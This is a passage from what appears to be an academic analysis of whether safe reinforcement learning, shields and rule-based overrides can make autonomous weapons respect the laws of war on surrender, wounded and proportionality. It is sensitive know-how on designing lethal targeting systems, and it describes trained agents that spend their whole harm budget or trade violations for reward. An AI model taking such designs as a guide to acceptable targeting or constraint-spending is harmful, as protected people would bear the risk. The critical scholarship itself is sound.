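Here δ is the maximum size of the change, and γ is the factor by which training discounts each later step. κ is the most that the new policy's choice changes the expected future cost in any state. With typical values of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400κ. Real updates do much better than this worst case, but the guarantee still applies to an average.

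### A budget of zero

Setting *d* = 0 allows only policies under which violations have probability zero. Costs cannot be negative, so no mission can offset a violation in another. If a fraction *p* of missions contained a violation, the average cost would be at least *p*, so the average can be zero only if *p* is zero. In the two-policy example, only A meets this limit, however large the rewards are.

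Training cannot prove that a policy meets this condition. If a policy completes 10,000 simulated missions without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

The multiplier rule also works poorly when the limit is zero. The measured cost can never be below the limit, so λ can never decrease, and one unlucky batch raises the penalty permanently. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add a small tolerance to their own method, partly so that λ can decrease, which means their limit is not quite zero either.

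They tested an ordinary multiplier agent in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for jobs such as reaching a goal and incurs costs for such things as entering hazard zones. When they set the cost budget to zero in 16 of these tasks, the agent's average cost stayed above zero in all 16. In one of them, the agent gave up the task, averaging a reward of −0.6 compared with 28.5 under the usual budget of 25, but it still averaged a cost of 8.2 per run.

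If the cost counted every protected person the agent struck, recognisable or not, a budget of zero would rule out all strikes at people, because every such strike carries some risk of hitting someone who is protected. That may be a good policy, and the ICRC wants a treaty to require it, but it is stricter than Article 41. To match the article, the designers have to count only strikes on people the agent recognised or should have recognised as protected, including those it failed to recognise because it skipped a feasible second look.

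### How often trained agents exceed a budget

The tests described here come from robotics, video games, industrial planning and medicine, and what they count as harm is mostly far milder than a real death. They still show how closely trained agents keep to a limit of this kind.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents to drive a simulated car to a series of goals with a cost budget of 25. They repeated the training five times and tested each trained agent over 1,000 episodes, or runs of the task. Besides the ordinary multiplier agent, they tested two versions of their own method, which penalises only the cost above the budget and gives the agent a record of how much of the budget it has used.

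| Agent | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48 |
| New method, one policy for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31 |
| New method, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33 |

The ordinary agent passes the usual test because its average is well under 25, but it exceeded the budget in more than a quarter of its episodes. Training with the new method removed most of these breaches, with a modest loss of reward.

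A change that makes breaches less frequent can also make them larger. In a simulated walking task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding a multiplier lowered the share of episodes over budget from 21% to 18%, but the average excess cost per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining breaches were worse. A designer who reported only the share of missions with a violation would miss that increase.

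Agents can also get worse as training continues. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports violation rates for a multiplier agent on several control tasks. On a simulated pendulum, the rate was 8% for the best saved version and 43% for the final one, with large differences between training runs. On a simulated quadrotor drone, the rate rose from 35% to 59%.

Tasks with many interlocking rules are harder still. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial problems such as running power stations and scheduling chemical plants. The most reliable algorithm stayed within its cost limit of 25 in five environments, and two algorithms did so in only one. Several also had much higher or lower costs in the final test than at the end of training. The tasks were difficult partly because their rules link decisions over time, so a small change in one action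 can suddenly make a later one infeasible. Decisions in a series of strikes are linked in much the same way.

The newest methods are better at limiting average cost. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) met the average-cost budget in all six settings of the HASARD benchmark. In several settings, their agent also earned more reward than a human baseline, at a lower average cost. Keeping an average within a limit may soon be a routine engineering problem, but progress on benchmarks does not settle whether an average is the right thing to limit.

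### Stricter limits

Researchers have developed several constraints that are harder to satisfy than a limit on the average.

The usual measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst missions, such as the worst 10%. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is 100.

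Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks and tested each trained policy over 100 episodes. Harm in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most policies also exceeded the budget on average, and the one that met it earned little reward. They then tried four families of stricter constraints on tasks with closely packed hazards, but reward collapsed before harm in the worst episodes came within budget. In running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget without losing the reward. They suggest that harm in the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A road where rescuers stand among the vehicles seems more like the tasks with closely packed hazards.

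For rare harms, a tail limit adds less than it seems to, because it is equivalent to a stricter limit on the overall average. If fewer than one mission in ten contains a violation, the worst tenth includes all of them, and its average is ten times the overall average. A tail limit of 0.1 is then the same as an ordinary limit of 0.01. In the two-policy example, the agent would run B in one mission out of fifty instead of one in five.

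**Limits on every state.** An ordinary budget lets careful missions on empty roads offset harm on crowded ones. A state-wise limit requires the expected future harm to be acceptable from each state the agent can reach. This rules out the lottery between A and B, because once B has begun, 0.5 violations are still expected. There are far too many states to set each one's penalty multiplier by hand, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to supply them. If the limit is above zero, expected harm can still reach it from every state, and the limit still averages over everyone on the road.

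*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining harm budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down. Harm can't be negative, so a spent budget never recovers, and from then on the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. In the ideal version, every run stays within the budget with probability one.

Trained networks fall well short of that. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a version of this method with a budget of 5, and its average cost was within that budget in five of six running and swimming tasks but in none of the 16 navigation tasks. Some problems of this kind are also hard in principle. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites hardness results for limits that must hold at every step with probability one.

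### When the battlefield differs from the simulator

All these limits apply to the simulated world. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well safety holds when that world changes. They trained eight algorithms to advise simulated diabetes patients on insulin and meals. Each policy was trained on one patient and then tested on nine others over seven simulated days.

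One algorithm failed even on its training patient. With the other seven algorithms, the share of time that blood sugar stayed in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on new patients. Scores on a clinical risk index, which training was supposed to keep below 5, rose from between 3.3 and 4.8 to between 5.7 and 6.6. A weapon's designers would avoid the severe handicap of learning from one patient by training on many varied scenes. But they would also have to account for an enemy that can change how it fights, a kind of variation missing from this test, where the patients differed only in their physiology.

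*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected cost in the real world is at most the cost in simulation plus a term that grows with the mismatch between the two. The real mismatch is unknown, so the method runs a set of slightly different simulators and adds to the agent's cost wherever their predictions of what happens next differ. The paper reports that two real robots trained this way stayed within their limits from the start.

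That works for errors that make the simulators' predictions differ. If every simulator omits the villager who runs out to help, their predictions will match, and the agent will receive no extra penalty where its model is most wrong.

The definition of the cost can also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies existing methods' assumption that constraints remain valid after deployment as a key limitation. If soldiers start to surrender by following a drone, and the simulator does not include this sign, training assigns no cost to shooting them and the agent's measured violation rate will not change.

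### How it fares against the legal requirements

Constrained learning handles changes of status well. The cost can depend on each person's condition at the moment of the strike. The agent also learns from whole missions, so it can learn that an early strike brings rescuers onto the road. With *d* = 0, the ideal agent in the convoy example waits and earns 7, whereas it would have earned 4 if it had relied instead on a check just before each strike.

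Designers need additional measures of harm to enforce the order of steps and duties to act. If the state records whether anyone has warned a medical unit, they can count a strike as harm when it comes before the unit has ignored a warning. They can also count every minute that the agent delays passing on the location of the wounded. Each measure needs its own limit, because a single total lets an agent offset more of one harm with less of another. Safety Gymnasium uses such a total, adding together harms such as entering a hazard and knocking into a vase. The model allows any number of separate limits, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested an agent with one for each kind of harm.

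The cost function can also reflect what an attacker should have recognised, as long as the designers can specify what a careful observer would have seen in each simulated scene. They must not use the agent's own detector for this, because the agent could then lower its cost by looking less.

The method fails the two most basic requirements whenever *d* is above zero. The law does not allow protection to be traded for military gain, and the multiplier is the rate at which the agent makes that trade. The law also protects each person, while the budget limits only a total, in which the ten people struck by policy B are offset by all those whom policy A spared. A budget of zero meets both requirements in theory, but training cannot show that an agent has kept to it.

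Expected cost suits the proportionality rule better, because that rule permits some incidental harm, assessed by what the attacker expected. But a fixed limit *d* would still be wrong, because the permitted harm depends on the military advantage of each attack.

### Tolerating error and planning for it

A defender of budgets can answer that no army achieves zero error. Soldiers shoot people who are trying to surrender, through fear, haste or bad light, and few armies know how often. With an explicit budget, commanders at least have a number they can inspect, test and lower. If human troops would commit 0.3 violations per mission and a machine commits 0.1, insisting on zero could lead to more deaths. The threshold ε in the previous section also allows some risk, so a critic who accepts ε needs a reason to reject *d*.

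A threshold on doubt, together with a duty to look again, allows for the mistakes that remain after the system has done everything feasible to avoid them. In a constrained Markov decision process, by contrast, the agent uses its whole budget whenever that brings more reward. In the two-policy example, the agent could have run A every time and harmed nobody. It ran B in one mission out of five because B earned more reward, so its plan included violations it could have avoided.

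The budget also doesn't distinguish accidents from choices. An agent that shoots one surrendering soldier every ten missions because it misreads him through smoke has the same expected harm as one that shoots just as often but recognises the surrender and fires because the soldier is beside a valuable truck. The law treats these cases very differently, and an army that authorised its troops to kill one prisoner every ten missions could not defend itself by citing the low average.

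Better equipment would not necessarily reduce violations either. Suppose a new sensor halves policy B's violations to 0.25 per mission. The agent can then run B in two missions out of five, which raises its reward from 6.8 to 7.6 but leaves the expected number of violations at 0.1.

The defence is right about measurement, but an army can measure errors without permitting them. Its engineers can train the agent with a budget of zero, or remove forbidden actions from its choices, and then count the violations that still occur in independent tests. A commander could use that count to decide whether to field the system at all, but the agent should never be given it as a number of violations it may commit.

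## Shielding: blocking actions that could lead to a violation

A shield prevents the agent from taking forbidden actions. It does not weigh harm against reward, so a convoy's value does not affect which actions the shield allows. It also blocks any action that harms nobody now but could lead to a point where no later choice can prevent a violation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so a monitor that reacts only when the car starts to fall is useless.

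### From a written rule to permitted actions

Engineers build such a shield in five steps:

1. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language **G** means "at every step", **F** means "at some step from now on" and **X** means "at the next step". For person *i* on the convoy's road, the rule could be **G** ¬(hit*ᵢ* ∧ protected*ᵢ*), which means that at no step does a strike hit person *i* while that person is protected.
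2. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It reads what happens at each step and enters an error state as soon as the events break the rule.
3. The engineers add an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment that lists everything the environment might do next, however unlikely.
4. A program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. It starts with every position except the errors, removes each one where all of the agent's actions might lead out of the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining positions, called the winning region, are those from which the agent can always avoid a violation.
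5. During the mission, the shield allows an action only if every response in the abstraction keeps the game inside the winning region.

The procedure works for safety properties, whose breach happens at a definite step.

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate shielding on a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while a valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, so up to 6 litres may enter before it can close. The shield therefore stops the valve from opening whenever the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room. Like opening the valve, launching a missile that nobody can call back commits the system to what follows.

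Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment does only what the abstraction allows, such a shield prevents any violation and always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment consistent with the abstraction. But if the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the agent wins the game by definition, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything that happens afterwards.

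A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing any forbidden action it picks. In the convoy example, this difference matters less than whether the shield is added during or after training. A shield added after training allows the first strike, because the agent can still spare the rescuers by holding fire later. The shield then blocks the second strike, and the mission earns 4, as it did with a check before each strike. If the shield is active during training, the agent learns that striking at once earns only 4, so it waits and earns 7.

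### An automaton for one person

The formula above treats "protected" as a simple fact about each moment, but under Article 41 a person's status depends on what he did earlier. A second automaton can keep track of this. For one soldier on the convoy's road, it needs four states:

| State | What changes it | Next state | May the system aim at him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | He seems to give up, or to be badly hurt | Surrendering or disabled | Yes |
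| Surrendering or disabled | Another look makes it clear that he is out of the fight | Protected | Not until another look settles it |
| | Another look shows that he is still fighting | Fighting | |
| Protected | He commits a hostile act or tries to escape | Protection lost | No |
| Protection lost | He surrenders again, is disabled, or guards overpower him | Protected | Yes, but an escaping prisoner of war only as an extreme measure and after a warning |

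Suppose the camera shows two soldiers sitting by a truck with their rifles on the ground. One surrendered ten minutes ago and the other is resting. The law protects only the one who surrendered, but nothing in the current image distinguishes them. The automaton can distinguish them because, after a surrender, it stays in the "protected" state until some event changes that state. When engineers pair the automaton's state with the state of the environment, the relevant history becomes part of the present state, as a Markov decision process requires.

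The second row is slightly stricter than the law, which does not presume that a known soldier is surrendering. The row makes the system take a second look, which Article 41 may require anyway.

Several legal disputes are about which events should trigger a particular transition. Under the ICRC's view, a civilian who fights from time to time moves from "protection lost" back to "protected" whenever he stops, while under the US view he doesn't if he has a pattern of taking part. Whether a surrendered man loses protection by disobeying an order depends on whether disobedience is on the list of hostile acts. The program needs an answer for every event, so the designers have to settle these questions and write down their answers, which lets a lawyer find them and object.

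### Strikes that nobody can recall

Suppose a soldier is fighting when the system launches a strike at him, and that in each time step there is a 5% chance that he surrenders or is disabled and so becomes protected. For *k* steps after launch, nobody can call the strike off. The chance that he is protected by the time it lands is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 9.8% for *k* = 2 and 14.3% for *k* = 3.

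The original kind of shield would block both strikes because it ignores probabilities. The soldier might surrender in any step, so only a strike that the system can call off until the last moment is certain to comply. Designers have to accept some risk to permit any other strike. A risk limit of 10% per strike would allow *k* = 2 and block *k* = 3.

If the system makes ten strikes with *k* = 2, each at a different soldier, the chance that at least one hits a protected person is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even though every strike is within its limit.

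Most of these hits would probably not breach Article 41, because a man who raises his hands while the missile is in the air does so too late for anyone to act on it. The duty to cancel an attack also can't require users to stop a missile when they no longer can. The answer changes if the soldier had thrown away his rifle before launch and the system didn't check. It may also change if the person at risk is a villager running to help. The duty to choose weapons that keep civilian harm low may then oblige users to pick a weapon they can recall until the last second, if they have one.

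Designers therefore have to decide what the shield should count. If it counts only breaches of Article 41, a soldier's status matters only until the last moment when the system could still call off the strike. This creates a bad incentive for the system to commit to strikes earlier, because surrenders after that point are not counted. Counting every hit on a person who is protected at the moment of impact is stricter than the law, but it accounts for the danger of a long delay between commitment and impact.

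### Limits on risk over a whole mission

One remedy for the 64% is to divide a single limit on the chance of a violation over the whole run into an allowance for each step. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the shield has a backup policy, which the agent learns separately and which only tries to avoid violations. The shield allows an action if the chance of ever breaking the rule, assuming the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards, is below that step's allowance. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the whole run stays within the limit if the allowances add up to no more than the limit and the backup policy can meet it from the start.

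If an overall risk limit of 10% is divided equally among ten strikes, each is allowed a 1% risk. One step without the possibility of recall carries a 5% risk, so the shield would block all ten strikes. An unequal division could allow two such steps in the mission, for a total risk of 9.8%. Goodall and Belardinelli find equal shares generally too cautious and prefer a running balance, from which the shield deducts only the immediate risk of each action. In four simulated tasks, their method earned more reward than an earlier shield with the same kind of guarantee. The measured safety rate was above the target in three tasks. In the fourth, it was 95.1%, below the 96% target but within the margin of error.

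*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that allowing any risk of a violation has another drawback. If the limit on that risk is zero, a shield can make every agent safe without ever interfering with an agent that is already safe. For any limit between 0 and 1, there are problems, some with only five states, in which no shield can do both.

In the convoy version of the proof, the column takes the north road or the south road with equal probability. On either road, the agent can hold fire or make a strike that is certain to hit a protected person. The limit is a 50% chance of a violation per mission, so an agent that would strike on only one road is within it, but an agent that would strike on both is not. When the agent proposes to strike on the north road, the shield cannot tell what it would have done on the south road. If the shield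 allows strikes on both roads, an agent that would strike on both exceeds the limit, and if it blocks strikes on either road, it interferes with an agent that would strike only on that road and was within the limit.

Such a limit weights the risk of an action by the chance that a mission reaches the point where the action is taken. With a limit of 10%, a shield can meet its specification and still allow a strike that is certain to kill a man surrendering on the road, as long as that situation arises in no more than one mission in ten.

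Heck and colleagues tested their shields on several simulated tasks. In a drone delivery task, an agent that cared only about its reward reached an unsafe state in 24% of runs. With the limit at 20%, three shields gave very different results:

| Shield | Chance of an unsafe state | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk shield of the original kind | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed limit on the risk each action adds | 24% | 100% |
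| New shield, built from records of the agent's choices | 20% | 66% |

Like the 10% limit per strike, the fixed limit on each action failed because small risks add up. The new shield worked as designed, but it used the entire 20% allowance, much as an agent trained under a harm budget does. That may be ideal for a delivery company, but the ban on attacking the wounded permits no such allowance.

### When the model is wrong

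If engineers estimate the figure of 5% per step from data and treat it as exact, the shield's guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimated probability with a range that very likely contains the true value, and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. They prove that every policy the shield permits then stays within the overall limit, with the same high confidence. The shield tracks from step to step how much of the permitted risk remains.

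This greatly affects the recall example. Suppose observers watched 100 soldiers for one step each and five became protected. The usual 95% range for the true rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. At the upper end, a strike with *k* = 2 has a 21% chance of hitting a protected person, and even *k* = 1 exceeds the 10% limit, so a robust shield would block both. If observers had watched 1,000 soldiers and 50 became protected, the upper end would fall to about 6.5%. The shield would then allow *k* = 1 but still block *k* = 2, which carries a risk of nearly 13%.

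In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few or moderate numbers of samples, shields built on point estimates often missed the required safety level, although the agents using them earned good rewards. The robust shields met that level. With too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, and the method produced none. For a weapon, that would be useful, because the designers would learn that they do not know enough to field it.

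Wider ranges do not help with events that are missing from the data, and neither does training on several varied simulators. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out an event just because it never appeared. Engineers have to list the possible events or assume that any possible event has at least some minimum probability. Either the list or the assumed minimum can be wrong in a war.

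### Shielding when the system cannot be sure what it sees

So far the shield has had direct access to each person's true status. A real shield would depend on a detector that makes mistakes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) proposes a detector that outputs a set of possible states, large enough to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. If the set for a man on the road includes "protected", the shield blocks the system from firing at him.

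Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that the 95% may no longer hold when the agent's own behaviour changes which states it encounters. A strike that raises the share of protected people from 10% to 60% is one such change. Their method estimates the detector's error rates separately for each true state, so a change in the mix of people doesn't invalidate the estimates. It then tracks every belief consistent with the observations and the range of possible error rates, and allows an action only if it is probably safe under all of those beliefs.

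The numbers from their worked example fit the convoy well. Suppose the chance that a man is a lawful target is between 40% and 60%. The detector labels him a fighter, which it does for 70% to 90% of lawful targets and 20% to 40% of protected people. The chance that he is a lawful target is now between 54% and 87%. A shield that used the middle of each range would put it at 73%, and would permit a strike if the designers had set the threshold at 60%. Scarbro and Mangal's shield uses 54% and blocks it. (A threshold of 60% would be absurdly low for a weapon, but the calculation works the same way at 99%.)

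This was tested in simulation on an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi and on a grid where 50 positions produce only three different observations. Each run ended as safe, a failure, or "stuck", meaning the shield had blocked every action.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | One best estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% |
| Taxiing aircraft | All consistent beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% |
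| Grid with obstacles | One best estimate | 16% | 52% |
| Grid with obstacles | All consistent beliefs | 6% | 80% |

In a separate comparison on the taxiing task, the set-based shield failed least often, in 12.5% of runs, but it was stuck in 85.5%.

The most cautious settings suit a weapon best, because being stuck usually means holding fire, which is lawful, whereas an aircraft stuck on a taxiway is a nuisance. The failure rates are still worrying, because they arose even in small simulations whose designers knew exactly how each action would change the situation. Smoke and dust also change the detector's error rates, and the method covers such changes only if the new rates fall within the ranges estimated beforehand.

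The formal guarantee also weakens over time. Scarbro and Mangal prove that if each action has at least a 95% probability of being safe, and a safe action never leads out of the safe states, the chance of staying safe for *H* steps is at least 0.95*ᴴ*. For 20 steps, that lower bound is about 36%. The actual safety rate may be much higher, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### Dead ends and other agents

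*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software tool that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks those above a threshold. If every action is above the threshold, the tool permits the least risky one. This is sensible for a robot that must do something, but if a weapon's only options were different strikes, the tool would permit the one with the lowest risk of violating the prohibition instead of blocking them all.

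Holding fire normally complies with a ban on striking, so the shield should almost never run out of permitted actions. The exceptions arise when inaction is also dangerous or when the law requires action. For example, an airborne weapon that is running out of power has to come down somewhere, perhaps on a road full of wounded people. A shield of the original kind would have turned it back while it could still reach a safe landing place, but only if the shield's model included the battery and the people.

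Other people and machines make the model much harder to write. Pranger and Könighofer's tool can treat everyone outside the agent's control as an adversary who always makes the worst possible move. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on predicting human behaviour. But the worst case is that every soldier surrenders just after launch and every villager runs towards the blast, so the shield blocks nearly all strikes that nobody can call off after launch. The alternative is to assign probabilities to what people do, which brings back the problem of estimating those probabilities.

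The number of combinations also grows quickly. If each person has four possible statuses, 20 people on a road have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Heck and colleagues' largest test model had about 87,000 states, and Scarbro and Mangal's strictest method was already impractical for a grid with 344 states. Designers could give each person a separate small shield, but the shields would not be independent, because one explosion can harm several people at once and change the status of others.

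Swarms add another gap. If ten drones each carry a shield with a 10% limit and each make one strike with *k* = 2, the chance of at least one hit on a protected person is again 64%, although no drone has exceeded its limit. One drone may also disable a man whom another has already targeted. Unless the drones share a single limit on risk and their records of people's status, the swarm can break the rule even if every shield works perfectly.

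### Duties to act

A shield can also enforce a duty to act if the duty has a deadline, which makes it a safety property. Engineers can write the rule "report the position of any wounded person within *d* steps" as

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{wounded seen} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le d}\,\text{position reported})$$

As the deadline approaches, the shield blocks every action that would make the report late, until reporting is the only one left.

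Goodall and Belardinelli tested a rule of this form in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers. The rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton needed 31 states, mainly to count down the time. The agent kept its violation rate low and scored higher than the other methods they tried. But this version used a learned model of the game, so it had no guarantee as strong as the one for small, fully known environments.

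*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) handles deadlines by adjusting the agent's movements instead of blocking them. A simulated robot must reach moving targets within set times without knowing where the targets will go. The method uses each target's top speed to calculate the latest time the robot can set off. In one task, the robot had to visit one of two moving charging stations in every window of 90 steps, and it complied in 99.56% of training runs. In a harder task with two randomly moving targets and a charger, it complied in 95.2%.

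Most of the failures were late arrivals. When the robot can't move fast enough, the method extends the deadline by as little as possible, and Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay. A short delay might be acceptable for a duty to report the wounded, because a slightly late report can still save someone, but a protective ban can't be relaxed in this way.

Even a perfect deadline shield can only require actions the machine can take. No formula written before the mission can list everything that will turn out to be a possible measure under Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention.

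### What shielding preserves of the law

Shields work best for rules about changes of status and the order of steps. The status automaton updates when people surrender or return to the fight, and temporal logic is designed to express order. The rule "No strike on the medical unit until it has ignored a warning" takes one line. If nobody gives the warning, the shield blocks the strike for the whole mission.

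The standard of what an attacker should have recognised is harder to write as a rule. Engineers can require the system to take every feasible second look before it strikes, so that the agent cannot skip one to meet a deadline. But they have to define in advance which looks are feasible in which circumstances. They also have to rely on the detector's labels. If the detector mislabels a wounded man's crawl as an advance, the shield permits the strike and records no violation.

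A shield with a risk limit of zero meets the two requirements that harm budgets fail. It blocks any strike on someone the system has identified as protected, however high the reward, and it applies to each person separately, so sparing others does not make such a strike permissible. A limit above zero for the whole mission meets neither requirement, because the agent can take the permitted risk where the reward is highest.

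As with a harm budget, however, a limit of zero on all error would block every strike at a person. States that reject that result have to tolerate some chance of error, ε, and the least harmful place to allow it is in judging whether a person is protected, after every feasible check. The shield can then absolutely ban strikes on anyone whose estimated chance of being protected is above ε. People whom the detector confidently misjudges would still be at risk, and that risk adds up over many strikes.

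## Rule-based overrides: checking each proposed strike against written rules

A rule-based override checks each proposed strike against written rules. It needs only facts about the present and the proposed strike, such as whether the man in view has his hands up, whereas a shield needs a model of how the battle may develop. At most, an override has to predict the effects of that one strike to apply the rule on proportionality. Engineers can therefore add an override to an agent whose inner workings they don't understand, and a lawyer can read the rule that blocked a strike.

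An override added to a finished agent acts too late, so the mission over the convoy scores 4 instead of 7.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described and simulated an "ethical governor" in 2009. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it examines only lethal actions. It has six main parts:

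1. The evidence generator turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a hospital". Each identification comes with a degree of certainty, which has to reach a threshold set for the mission.
2. A shared store holds these statements. The governor recomputes them whenever it receives a new proposal.
3. Two databases hold the rules. One contains lasting bans taken from the laws of war, and the other contains the rules of engagement, which are the commander's orders on when to use force in this mission.
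4. The interpreter tests the proposal against the bans and then looks for an order that requires the strike.
5. The damage estimator searches for the least harmful way to carry out the strike, and rejects the strike if even that would do too much harm for a target of that importance.
6. The permitter is the gate itself. It lets the strike through or turns it into a harmless action.

If *B* stands for the bans and *R* for the orders that require force, the interpreter's test is

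$$\text{permit} = \neg(B_1 \lor \dots \lor B_m) \land (R_1 \lor \dots \lor R_n)$$

A strike may therefore go ahead only if no ban applies and at least one order does. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) defends the second condition by arguing that permission alone is too weak a reason to kill. This condition also gives the governor a safe default, which is to hold fire in any situation that no order covers. If a ban applies because the target has surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

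Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike because of a ban on attacking cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to strike that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

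These demonstrations show that the logic works when it is given correct facts. Neither scenario included a surrendering or wounded soldier, and the design assumes that machines will eventually identify targets accurately enough. The damage estimator is weaker. Its table has five levels of target importance and four levels of civilian harm, and it accepts even "high" harm at the highest level of importance. The designers called the values hypothetical, but any table that accepts the top category of harm for the most important targets is legally flawed, because it treats no number of civilian deaths as excessive for those targets.

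### A weapon that can only refuse

A component that checks for much less may be safer. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, is prone to error. They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. A human chooses the target in the usual way, and the weapon checks only for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites and signs of surrender. If it unexpectedly detects one, it does not carry out the order and switches to a fail-safe behaviour.

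A rule-based override can block an attack but cannot start one. If it mistakenly detects a red cross, the attacker loses a target. If it misses a real one, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the override. Adding the override therefore cannot put protected people at greater risk unless commanders come to rely on it and check their targets less carefully.

An enemy could try to fool the weapon by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, that attackers can check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross, and that the weapon reacts only to protected objects the human planners did not expect. Camouflage could also hide a real emblem. In one experiment, an image classifier mistook every altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Galliott and Scholz point to a second team, whose detector first had to find the sign in the scene and identified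 every altered sign correctly. This offers some reassurance that a weapon could recognize emblems, but very little that it could recognize a wounded man lying in smoke.

The condition that the protected object be unexpected causes a problem when a weapon makes repeated strikes. After the first strike on the convoy, everyone should expect wounded soldiers and rescuers on the road. If that general expectation were enough to switch off the refusal, the refusal would not protect the people who most need it. The condition is acceptable only if "expected" means that a human has considered this particular person or emblem and found the strike lawful.

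### Filtering by law and ranking by advantage

An override can also review a whole list of possible attacks. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) outlines a hypothetical system that lists the possible attacks, predicts the results of each, and scores them for military advantage and incidental harm to civilians. It then discards every attack that fails any of five tests: weapons treaties, the commander's goals, proportionality, harm minimisation, and a rule in Article 57 of Protocol I for choosing between targets. Under that rule, an attacker who could gain a similar advantage from several targets must attack the one that endangers civilians least. The system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

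Kwik and his co-authors use opaque neural networks to make the predictions but keep the legal tests explicit, so that people can see which test an option failed. The tests are still only as reliable as the predictions. If the network predicts two injured civilians where a careful analyst would expect ten, the system will record the attack as lawful.

The harm-minimising test selects the option *y* whose ratio of incidental harm (IH) to military advantage (MA) is lower than that of every other option *x*:

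$$\frac{IH_y}{MA_y} < \frac{IH_x}{MA_x}$$

Suppose attack A has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 4, and attack B has a harm of 6 and an advantage of 20. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.5 and 0.3, so the test selects B, which does three times as much harm as A.

Article 57, by contrast, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid incidental civilian harm, "and in any event" to minimise it. They must minimise the harm itself, whatever the advantage gained per casualty. If A would achieve what the commander needs, B causes extra harm for an advantage the mission does not require. If only B would achieve it, A is not a real alternative, and the commander may choose B as long as the harm is not excessive. Kwik and colleagues recognise in their text that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. But their formula makes rejection mandatory,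 since it discards A even when the commander would be content with it.

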